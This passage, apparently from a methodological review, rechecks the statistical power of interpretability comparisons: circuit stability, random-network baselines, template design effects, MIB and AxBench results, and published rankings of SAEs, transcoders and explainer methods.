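The scorer's preference for A cancels out because it appears in both of the scorer's averages. This leaves the human gap, reduced slightly because the 200 features seem to have favoured A a little more than usual.

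When unlabelled features far outnumber labelled ones, a scorer reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between the human differences and the scorer's differences. Detecting a gap of 0.03 when the human differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 takes 197 labelled features without a scorer. If r is 0.6, the scorer reduces that by 36%, to about 126. With only a few dozen labelled features, the estimate of λ is unreliable. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for small samples.

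For comparing explainers, it is therefore more useful to choose a scorer by how well its score differences between explainers correlate with the human differences than by how well its scores correlate with human scores. The scores can correlate highly because the scorer and the human rater agree about which features are hard to describe, even if they disagree about which explainer described each feature better. A scorer whose differences correlate with the human differences at 0.3 saves only 9% of the human labels, however highly the scores themselves correlate.

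## Comparing methods over prompts: circuits, probes and steering

Researchers use circuit methods, probes and steering methods to make claims about how a model handles prompts. These methods produce no descriptions for a scorer to grade, and researchers usually test them on a sample of prompts instead of features. The earlier formulas still apply, but prompts are often much more alike than randomly chosen features, and a comparison usually also covers several tasks and models.

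A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. A faithfulness score measures how much of the behaviour remains when a researcher replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit. One common test behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The replacement activity typically comes from an altered prompt, for example one with a different name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define:

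faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m is how strongly the model's output favors the right answer over the answer that fits the altered prompt. A score of 1 means that m is the same for the circuit as for the full model.

### Circuits vary more than their scores

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when the prompts or settings change. They studied three behaviours in GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

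Their circuit methods score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over the prompts and keep the most important connections. When they calculated exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster method that estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts divides the error by ten, so this variation is not very serious for a single strong connection. It matters more near the cutoff, where small errors decide which of many connections with similar scores enter the circuit.

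Méloux and colleagues then used the bootstrap to draw 100 new sets of prompts and found a circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The figures are averages over the five model-task pairs used in all three experiments.

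| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The low overlap under resampling is good evidence that one dataset is not enough to determine a circuit's structure. The differences between the rows are harder to trust. New datasets should vary about as much as bootstrap samples of the same size, but for Llama on IOI, the average circuit error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size of the datasets.

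Across bootstrap samples, circuit error varied much less than the circuits themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05 for a given model and task. Changing the method's settings gave a similar result. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven settings had a circuit error of 0.19 or 0.20, but their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. A researcher can therefore have good evidence that a method finds faithful circuits without being sure which connections belong in them.

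Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also recommend testing other settings and ways of altering the prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. How strict this threshold is depends heavily on the circuit's size. Two seven-connection circuits that share six connections have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. GPT-2's circuit for verb agreement had only one connection and an overlap of 1 in every sample.

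### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many interpretability methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The researchers used a standard analysis that tested many brain regions without correcting for multiple comparisons, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

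Its remedy is to run the whole method on B randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Adding prompts does not lower this limit.

The paper applies the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, a language model, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places did significantly better on the trained model's final layers than on layers with random weights.

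A probe that fails this test may still detect real information, because much of what identifies a noun is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The test measures whether training the network added anything, not whether the information is present. Researchers therefore have to choose the comparison that fits their claim, such as randomising only some layers or shuffling the labels.

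"Dead Salmons" also recommends that researchers state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is, and which alternatives remain. Listing the alternatives matters because some fit equally well on every prompt. Suppose two parts of a model, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either part is 1. Circuits containing only A, only B, or both are all perfectly faithful, so no number of prompts can separate them. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the full model then outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0.

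### A thousand prompts from five templates

Researchers often generate prompts by filling templates with different names or numbers. If they fill 5 templates in 200 ways each, the 1,000 prompts are clustered by template, just as test texts are clustered by feature, so they carry much less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts.

Let m now be the number of prompts per template, n the total number of prompts, σ² the variance of their scores, and ρ the correlation between scores from the same template. The variance of the average score is:

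(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the design effect. It comes from adding up the covariances between each prompt and the other m − 1 prompts from its template. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. The 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 1,000/20.9, or 48, independent ones.

| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
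| 0.01 | 3.0 | 334 |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 100.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 180.1 | 5.6 |

As the number of prompts per template grows, the equivalent number of independent prompts approaches the number of templates divided by ρ. With 5 templates and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 50, so a million prompts would be hardly better than 1,000. Adding templates helps much more. With 100 templates and 10 prompts each, 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to 526 independent prompts.

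When two methods run on the same prompts, ρ should be the intraclass correlation of the differences between their scores. A pilot study can estimate it with the earlier formula, using templates in place of features. The analysis should use one average difference per template, or clustered standard errors. With only five templates, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to be significant.

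As with the nouns and verbs in Clark's example, the correction is needed only for claims that go beyond the five templates. Claims about a behaviour such as IOI usually go beyond them.

### What MIB can resolve

MIB compares circuit methods on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC). It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and leaves out model-task pairs where the model does the task poorly. Eleven pairs remain, counting the easy and hard ARC questions separately. MIB also includes a small model with a known circuit.

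Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and summarise the results in two scores. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. The score tables give no confidence intervals.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB and lists the number of prompts in each test set. The MDE also depends on the standard deviation of the differences between two methods across prompts. The next table uses an assumed value of 0.3, on a scale where the full model's average preference for the right answer is 1. The last column also uses an assumed correlation of 0.1 within templates. Mueller and colleagues used six arithmetic templates and divided 43 IOI templates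 among four datasets, with about 11 in each if the split was even.

| Task | Test prompts | MDE, independent prompts | MDE, allowing for templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA | 50 | 0.12 | not calculated |
| ARC, hard questions | 586 | 0.035 | no templates |
| Arithmetic, each operation | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| IOI | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.085 |

Mueller and colleagues generated 10,000 IOI prompts for each dataset. Testing on all of them would be equivalent to testing on about 106 independent prompts, compared with 98 for the 1,000 prompts in the table.

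MIB's larger gaps are well above these limits. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 with replacement activations from altered prompts and 0.29 with average activations. Random circuits scored 0.75. But the best methods often differ by only 0.01, which this benchmark probably cannot detect on a single task. The assumed 0.3 may be too high for two circuits that both reproduce the model almost exactly, so publishing the scores for each prompt would be very useful.

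### Noise over tasks

The earlier variance formula for features and texts also applies to an average over several tasks, with tasks replacing features and prompts replacing texts. Adding prompts therefore does not reduce the variance that comes from differences between tasks.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs, a refinement of EAP, has the best average results on both CMD and CPR. The next table compares its published scores with those of a closely related method, EAP-IG-activations. Positive numbers mean that EAP-IG-inputs did better.

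| Task | Combinations | Advantage on CMD | Advantage on CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4 | −0.005 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MCQA | 3 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| ARC | 3 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On CMD, the advantage of EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.026 across all 11 combinations, with a standard error of 0.022, and comes entirely from Llama's results on ARC. Even if prompt noise gave each combination a standard error of 0.03, using unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error of the average only to 0.020. On CPR, the advantage is significant across the 11 combinations (p ≈ 0.03) but not across the four tasks (p ≈ 0.09). Preferring EAP-IG-inputs is reasonable on this evidence, but four tasks are too few to be confident that its advantage would hold on a fifth.

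The shared task shows how an average can hide one bad result. Arad and colleagues say a new way of selecting connections has especially strong CMD scores, where lower is better. Both this method and EAP-IG-inputs have scores on nine combinations of model and task. The new method is better by 0.01 on three, equal on three and worse on three. It is worse on average because of one large loss, for Llama on MCQA, where it scores 0.45 and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.14.

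Four tasks can be enough when the results are consistent. In a separate track, Mueller and colleagues tested whether SAE features isolate a variable, such as the country a city is in, better than a model's ordinary neurons do. This track adds a task about city facts to the first four. SAE features did worse in all 16 published comparisons that average over layers, which cover four of the five tasks. With one average per task, the gap is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. The result still depends on one family of published SAEs for each model.

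The models in a study are also a sample. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that attend to the previous token. Across nine training seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, these heads developed at a similar point in training, but their positions in the model varied more. A claim that a circuit uses a particular head may therefore hold only for the training run studied, however many prompts support it.

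### Probing and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about the concept. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had about 72 texts for detection and ten instructions for steering, five to choose the steering strength and five to score the result. Texts for the same concept form a cluster, so the sample size for comparing detection methods at each layer is 500 concepts, not 36,000 texts.

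The three best detectors had average AUCs of 0.942, 0.940 and 0.938, and a paired t-test found no significant difference. Difference-in-means had the highest average, but ReFT-r1, which ranked third, beat it on three of the four layers by 0.004 to 0.019 and lost by 0.052 on the other. With the layers as the sample, the 95% interval for the average lead of difference-in-means over ReFT-r1 runs from about −0.05 to 0.06.

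For steering, a language model rated the outputs on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894, while SAEs averaged 0.165. Prompting was far ahead on every layer, and chance in the choice of concepts cannot explain a gap this large. Smaller gaps between the other methods are less certain, especially for full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues tested on only 20 concepts. If the differences between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.5 across concepts, the MDE would be 0.31 with 20 concepts and 0.06 with 500. Full finetuning trailed LoReFT, a form of finetuning that trains fewer parameters, by 0.064 on one layer and 0.008 on another, both well below 0.31.

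The SAE result also depends on how researchers choose and label the features. Wu and colleagues mostly used existing automatic labels and acknowledged that poor labels partly explained the low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method, which removed most of the gap between SAEs and LoRA, another form of finetuning. Testing more concepts with the old labels could not have done this. Prompting would probably still be ahead, because LoRA had averaged 0.615 in AxBench.

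## Rechecking published comparisons of explainers and dictionaries

Many papers rank explainers or dictionaries by the scores of their explanations, and most give enough detail to check whether the sample could support the ranking. This section covers papers from 2025 or 2026 that rank explainers, dictionaries or other parts of a language model by how interpretable they are, and whose sample size can be worked out. Older rankings, such as those of Bills and colleagues, are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

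Seven papers that fit this rule are:

- Paulo and colleagues, who compared explainer models and dictionaries of different sizes.
- Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, who compared SAEs with a related kind of network.
- Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, who compared SAE features with neurons on factual statements.
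- Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, who proposed RouteSAE, an SAE that draws on several layers of a model.
- Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, who compared structured descriptions with ordinary English ones.
- Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, who built an agent that revises its own descriptions.
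- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, who trained SAEs on passages instead of single tokens.

They are not a random sample, so the share of their claims that hold up is not an estimate for the whole field.

### Checking a gap without using the gap

This section compares each published gap with the study's minimum detectable effect (MDE), calculated from the spread of scores the paper reports. If the paper doesn't report one, the calculation assumes a standard deviation of 0.15 for fuzzing and detection scores, and a correlation of 0.5 between the methods' scores when both describe the same features. Under these assumptions, if the methods are scored on separate samples, the MDE is about 0.06 with 100 features per method, 0.027 with 500, and 0.019 with 1,000.

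Calculating power from the observed gap instead would only restate the p-value, as Card and colleagues warned. A gap that just reaches significance always gives a calculated power of 50%, whether the study had 25 features or 25,000.

| Comparison | Sample per method | Texts per feature | Same sample? | Interval or test | Gap | MDE | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B or 8B as explainer | about 500 | 200 | Yes | Middle half of scores | 0.06 | 0.019 | Holds: large gap |
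| Dictionary of 131,000 or 16,000 features | about 500 | 200 | No | Middle half of scores | 0.03 | 0.027 | Doubtful: rare features missing |
| Skip transcoders or SAEs | 500 | 100 | No | None | 0.04 to 0.15 | 0.027 | Holds: large gap, four models |
| SAE features or neurons | about 15,000 facts | 6 | Yes | Paired t-test, Cohen's d | d = 1.3 | d = 0.02 | Holds: large gap |
| Passage-level or token-level SAE | 1,000 | 10 | No | None beside the main figures | 18 points | 5 points | Holds for one model and layer |
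| RouteSAE or TopK SAE | 100 | at least 4 | No | None | 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale of 1 to 5 | about 0.4 | Unclear: spread unreported, features filtered |
| Semantic regexes or ordinary descriptions | 1,300 | 10 or 20 to write the description | Yes | Paired t-test with a margin | −0.05 | 0.01 | "As accurate" does not hold |
| Agent's revised or first description | 60 to 1,600 | 24 | Yes | Range over two layers | Revised version wins 64% to 83% | 6 points with 300 features | Cannot be judged: four tries against one |

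The gaps for the first three rows are in fuzzing score, and the gap for semantic regexes is in detection score on GPT-2. For the agent, the MDE is measured from a win rate of 80%, the rate expected by chance if all its descriptions were equally good.

### Transcoders: a claim that survives

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reproducing a set of activations, it takes the input to one component of the model and tries to predict that component's output. The component here is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, the part of each layer that contains the neurons. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose also propose a skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

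f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

Here x is the input, the W terms are learned matrices and the b terms are learned constants. TopK keeps the K strongest features and sets the others to zero. The direct path handles the linear part of the block's behaviour, so the features only need to model the rest.

They trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the same text and scored 500 features from each by fuzzing and detection, using 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts per feature. Simulation takes more compute, so they scored only 50 features with it. The next table shows by how much the skip transcoders outscored the SAEs.

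| Model | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, K = 32 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.19 |
| Pythia-160M, K = 64 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 0.077 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.09 |

The abstract calls transcoder features "significantly more interpretable", but the paper reports no significance test or standard deviation for these scores. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error of each fuzzing or detection gap is about 0.0095, and the smallest gap, 0.038, is four times that.

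The missing standard deviation doesn't matter much. If scores lie between 0.5 and 1 and average m, their standard deviation cannot exceed √((m − 0.5)(1 − m)), which is about 0.24 for both methods on Gemma's fuzzing scores. At that limit, the standard error would be 0.015, and the gap of 0.041 would still be 2.7 standard errors. A few features may score below 0.5, but only a very unusual set of scores would make the gap nonsignificant.

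The simulation results are weaker. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the minimum detectable effect with 50 features per method is 0.14, and only two of the five gaps are that large. But all five favour the skip transcoder, and their average of 0.13 is about six standard errors above zero.

The more serious worry is that each row compares only one trained dictionary of each kind. If a dictionary's average fuzzing score varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.013 or more, the Gemma gap is no longer significant. For Llama, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.03. A stricter test treats the four models as the sample, after averaging the two rows for Pythia-160M. The average fuzzing gap is then 0.093, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.16. The interval is wide because there are only four models, but it excludes zero even though it allows for differences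 between training runs as well as between models.

Llama 3.1 70B was the only explainer and scorer. Uneven marking of the texts can inflate fuzzing scores, but it is unlikely to explain the gaps, because they are nearly the same under detection, which uses no marks. The transcoders had more rarely active features and fewer very frequently active ones. Rarely active features may be easier to describe because they respond to a narrower range of text. This would help explain the higher scores without making them wrong.

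The gap shrinks with each larger model, from about 0.13 for Pythia-160M to 0.04 for Gemma. The larger models also had bigger dictionaries, and Llama and Gemma used different text, so model size may not be the cause. Still, the results are weak evidence about models much larger than 2 billion parameters.

The claim also applies only to description scores. On sparse probing, the Gemma SAEs led by 0.9 to 4.0 percentage points at all three layers with published scores for both methods. On Pythia-160M, the skip transcoders led at five of six layers. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reasonably describe the two methods as similar on this test and their results on another benchmark as noisy.

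The paper makes the smaller claim that the direct path has no effect on interpretability. On Pythia-160M, skip transcoders scored 0.010 to 0.036 higher than ordinary transcoders. The gaps with K = 64 are above the MDE, so the direct path may improve interpretability. The data still support the practical point that adding the direct path does not lower description scores.

### Features, neurons and facts

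Chen, Cao and colleagues deserve credit for reporting paired t-tests and effect sizes. They studied which parts of two Gemma 2 models respond to factual statements, such as what language a person speaks or where a park is. GPT-4o mini described each feature or neuron, and they scored each description with a simulation test on six other statements. Features taken after the MLP block averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons.

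The paper's tables do not list the number of pairs in each test, but it can be calculated from the reported t and d. For a paired test, t = d√n, where n is the number of pairs and d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the comparison with neurons on the 2-billion-parameter model, t is 158.37 and d is 1.29, so n is (158.37/1.29)², or about 15,000. This suggests that the test treated each fact as an independent observation.

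With 15,000 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is a d of about 0.02, so almost any difference will be statistically significant. Features from after the MLP block performed better than features from inside it in the smaller model (d = 0.10) and worse in the 9-billion-parameter model (also d = 0.10), with p-values below 0.001 in both cases. Either result alone would have suggested a clear winner. Chen, Cao and colleagues instead conclude that the two kinds of feature perform similarly, and warn that p-values alone can mislead in large samples.

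The facts are also clustered in fewer than 40 relations, such as "was born in" or "plays the instrument", with about 400 facts per relation. If the differences within a relation correlate at 0.1, the design effect is about 40, and every t-statistic shrinks by a factor of 6.4. The small difference between the two kinds of feature then falls from 12.2 standard errors to 1.9 and is no longer significant. The advantage over neurons falls from 158 standard errors to 25 and remains significant.

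Paulo and colleagues found a similarly large advantage with a different method. On Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for neurons, even after they kept only the 32 most active neurons for each token. With 500 of each, that gap is about five times the MDE.

### A doubling in one model and one layer

An ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time, which Wang and colleagues argue encourages features for spelling and formatting. Their Mean-Chunk SAE encodes the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. To test it, they picked 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and had a language model examine ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its texts shared a meaning or function that no simple surface rule could explain.

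By this standard, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. For two proportions p and q from n features each, the standard error of the gap is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n), which is 1.9 percentage points here. The 95% interval for the gap is 13.8 to 21.4 points. Both percentages are out of all sampled features, including those with too little supporting text, so neither was inflated by leaving out difficult features.

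A second score tests each description on four active and four inactive texts, which is too few to score an individual feature precisely. If a description is right about 80% of the time on both kinds of text, its measured score has a standard deviation of about 0.14 from the choice of texts alone. Averaging over 1,000 features removes most of this noise. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, using only eight texts per feature raises the MDE from 0.019 to about 0.026. Testing many features on a few texts each was therefore a sensible design for ranking dictionaries.

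The study uses only layer 21 of one model, Qwen3.5-9B. If there was one training run per method, the share of high-level features would have to vary across seeds with a standard deviation of more than 6 points for the doubling to be nonsignificant. That seems unlikely, but it can't be checked from a single run. The doubling is also partly expected, because an average over a whole passage contains less information about any single token. The result is good evidence that the design works as Wang and colleagues intended, but much weaker evidence that every model or layer would show a doubling.

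### Gaps of 0.01 and missing spreads

Paulo and colleagues used the same test bed of more than 500 features to compare many settings, and they report the median and interquartile range of the scores for each. Medians vary about 25% more than averages from sample to sample, which raises the minimum detectable effect (MDE) from 0.019 to about 0.024.

Some of their conclusions rest on differences well above this limit. Descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and those by the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.70. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the score from 0.73 to 0.76. Other differences are too small to detect reliably with this sample. Scores were 0.76 with 40 examples and 0.75 with 60, and asking the explainer to reason step by step did not change the median. These results don't justify choosing one of these settings over another, except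 to save money.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions scored 0.75 on fuzzing, 0.01 below Llama 70B's. On detection, they scored 0.01 above Llama's. The 90% interval for Llama's advantage on fuzzing runs from about −0.004 to 0.024. The two explainers are therefore practically equal if a difference of 0.03 is too small to matter, but the data cannot rule out a difference of 0.02. Paulo and colleagues add that Claude might have done better with prompts designed for it. Scoring more features with the same prompts would not test this.

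They also had people write descriptions for 100 features, and concluded that these were similar to the models' descriptions. On simulation, however, the human descriptions had a median score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B. How certain this gap is depends on the spread of the scores, which is unclear. They report 0.28 to 0.32 as the middle half of Llama's simulation scores, which implies a standard deviation of only 0.03. But three features discussed individually in the paper scored 0.04, 0.19 and 0.73, and van der Ben and colleagues found standard deviations of about 0.2 or more. The gap is far too large to be chance if the published ranges are right, but it is two to three standard errors if the standard deviation is 0.2.

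Shi and colleagues compare RouteSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE but report no measure of spread for the ratings. RouteSAE uses a small network, called a router, to choose which layer's activations the SAE encodes for each input. GPT-4o rated 100 features from each SAE from 1 to 5. RouteSAE averaged above 4.4 at every sparsity level. The TopK SAE averaged just over 4.0 when it used 48 features per token and about 3.7 when it used 72.

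If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the MDE is 0.40, about the size of the smaller gap. The larger gap of 0.7 would be significant even if the ratings were as spread out as those two averages allow on a scale from 1 to 5. So RouteSAE's lead over TopK is probably not due to chance in which 100 features were picked.

A router that picked layers at random also beat the TopK SAE but lost to RouteSAE, so much of RouteSAE's gain may come from using several layers rather than from learning which layer to use. The gap between the random router and RouteSAE may be smaller than 0.4, the smallest difference that a comparison on 100 features can reliably detect.

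Rating more features would not correct any bias from the filter used to select them. Shi and colleagues kept only features whose activation exceeded a fixed threshold of 15 and that appeared in at least four contexts. RouteSAE had more than 4,000 such features, TopK more than 3,000, and a third design only about 200. They also found that raising the threshold raises the ratings. The same threshold may be stricter for one dictionary than for another, so part of the gap could come from the filter. GPT-4o also rated each feature from the same examples it used to explain it, with no test on new text.

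The paper calls these scores "indicative rather than definitive" because both the choice of features and GPT-4o's ratings are partly random. The caveat is reasonable, but the abstract and conclusion repeat the 22.3% improvement without it.

### Enough features, but only one pipeline

Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for larger SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features and 0.73 for one of 16,000. With about 500 features from each, this gap of 0.03 is roughly 2.5 standard errors.

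Their pipeline needs 140 activating texts per feature, so it cannot score very rare features. In their 10 million tokens of text, about 30% of the larger dictionary's features were active no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% of the smaller dictionary's. If the pipeline missed all of these features, and they would have scored 0.10 lower than the rest, including them would lower the larger dictionary's average by 0.03 and the smaller one's by 0.01. The gap would then shrink from 0.03 to 0.01. The rare features might equally well have scored higher, and testing 5,000 features from the same filtered lists would not show which.

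*Semantic Regexes* has an even larger sample. A semantic regex describes a feature as a pattern of exact strings, word families and categories, such as any time of day followed by the string "p.m." Boggust and colleagues compared these patterns with two kinds of ordinary English description. For max-acts, the explainer receives a feature's 20 strongest examples with the active tokens marked. For token-act-pair, which follows Bills and colleagues, it receives five examples with the activation of every token listed.

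The comparison covered 100 features per layer, or about 1,300 for GPT-2, and all three methods described the same features. It used a non-inferiority test, which is one half of an equivalence test and checks whether the new method is worse by less than a fixed margin, here 5 percentage points. This is the right kind of test for a claim that structured descriptions are as accurate as English ones.

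The claim is stronger than the results support. Across six scores and three sets of features, semantic regexes passed the non-inferiority test in only five of 18 cases. On GPT-2, their average detection score was 0.81, compared with 0.86 for max-acts. With these standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.004, so the gap of 0.05 is well over ten standard errors. Max-acts also scored higher on detection, fuzzing and purity in both sets of Gemma features. The sample was large enough to show that semantic regexes are less accurate by these measures.

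Boggust and colleagues repeated the experiment on 520 GPT-2 features, using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. They conclude that the choice of model does not affect the comparison. The next table shows the score of semantic regexes minus the score of each English method. Clarity measures how well texts written from a description activate the feature, compared with random texts. Responsiveness is a rescaled AUC that measures how well the description separates activating texts from others.

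| Score | Versus max-acts, GPT-4o mini | Versus max-acts, GPT-4o | Versus token-act-pair, GPT-4o mini | Versus token-act-pair, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Detection | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Fuzzing | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Responsiveness | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Purity | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The comparison between semantic regexes and max-acts looks much the same with either model, but the comparison with token-act-pair changes. With GPT-4o mini, semantic regexes were slightly ahead of token-act-pair on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness, and the main experiment found all three advantages significant. With GPT-4o, they fell behind on all three. The new gaps on detection and fuzzing are too small to be sure about, but the deficit of 0.06 on responsiveness is about seven standard errors. Testing every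 feature in the dictionary with GPT-4o mini would not have revealed that the result depends on the model.

The low scores may be partly due to the scorer. Boggust and colleagues point out that the models learned the pattern language from a short explanation and a few examples, and sometimes misread it. A scorer trained on the language might narrow the gap.

The paper's other claims are better supported. The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for max-acts. Five descriptions of the same feature, generated from different examples, were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes and 12.2% of the time for token-act-pair descriptions. That test used only 65 features, but the gap is about three standard errors even if the five descriptions of a feature always agree completely or not at all.

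### An agent with four chances to win

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent starts with an ordinary description of a feature, written in one attempt. It then writes texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description based on the results. It can do this up to four times. Seven scores, including detection and fuzzing, rank the original description against all the revisions. The paper counts how often the original comes first and how often any of the revisions does.

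| Explainer | Layer | Features | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando find that a revised description ranks first for about 80% of features with the two stronger models, and conclude that revision consistently beats the original. But each original is ranked against up to four revisions, and a random ranking of five equally good descriptions would put a revision first 80% of the time.

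The results for the stronger models are very close to this. The 95% interval for the original's share of wins is 16.5% to 25.6% for Gemini and 9% to 28% for Claude, and both include 20%. With GPT-4o mini, the original won almost twice as often as it would by chance, which could mean that a typical revision made the description worse.

The published win rates are compatible with anything from no benefit from the agent to a large one, because the true chance level is uncertain. Adding features would not narrow this range. The agent sometimes stops early, and with only two revisions the original would win a third of the time by chance. The revisions for a feature also tend to resemble each other. If they were practically identical, they would amount to one competitor, and the original would win half the time by chance. Gemini's 21% would then be strong evidence of improvement.

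The ranking is also noisy for any single feature. For example, one feature responds to informal French, which its original description did not mention. All four revisions mention informal French in discussions of technology, in slightly different words. Yet one of the seven scores, the effect size between the feature's activations on texts that should and should not activate it, ranged from −0.72 to 2.53 across the four. The detection score used only five texts of each kind. With this much noise, the best of several attempts will often look better than a single attempt even if nothing has improved.

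Wang and colleagues' steering test has a milder version of this problem. They tried at least five steering strengths for each feature and kept the best score, so a feature with no effect could still average above the neutral score of 50. However, they tried the same number of strengths for every SAE, so the ranking is still informative.

The French example suggests that the agent can correct real mistakes, but Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that a later revision is not always better than an earlier one and that weaker models may fail to improve a description. The agent cost an average of about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, compared with $0.0002 for a single attempt, so a modest improvement could be worth paying for.

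A fair test would let the agent choose its final description using one set of texts, then compare that description with the original on new texts. About 200 features would be enough to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from chance (50%). A second control could be to generate five descriptions without feedback and choose the best in the same way. This would show whether the benefit comes from the agent's experiments or just from having more attempts.

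## Rechecking studies that used human raters

Researchers check language-model scorers against human raters, but raters cost money, so studies that use them tend to be small. Card and colleagues found that many human-rating experiments in NLP could detect only very large differences. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) calculated their sample size before collecting the main data for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which is rare in interpretability.

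### A sample size chosen in advance

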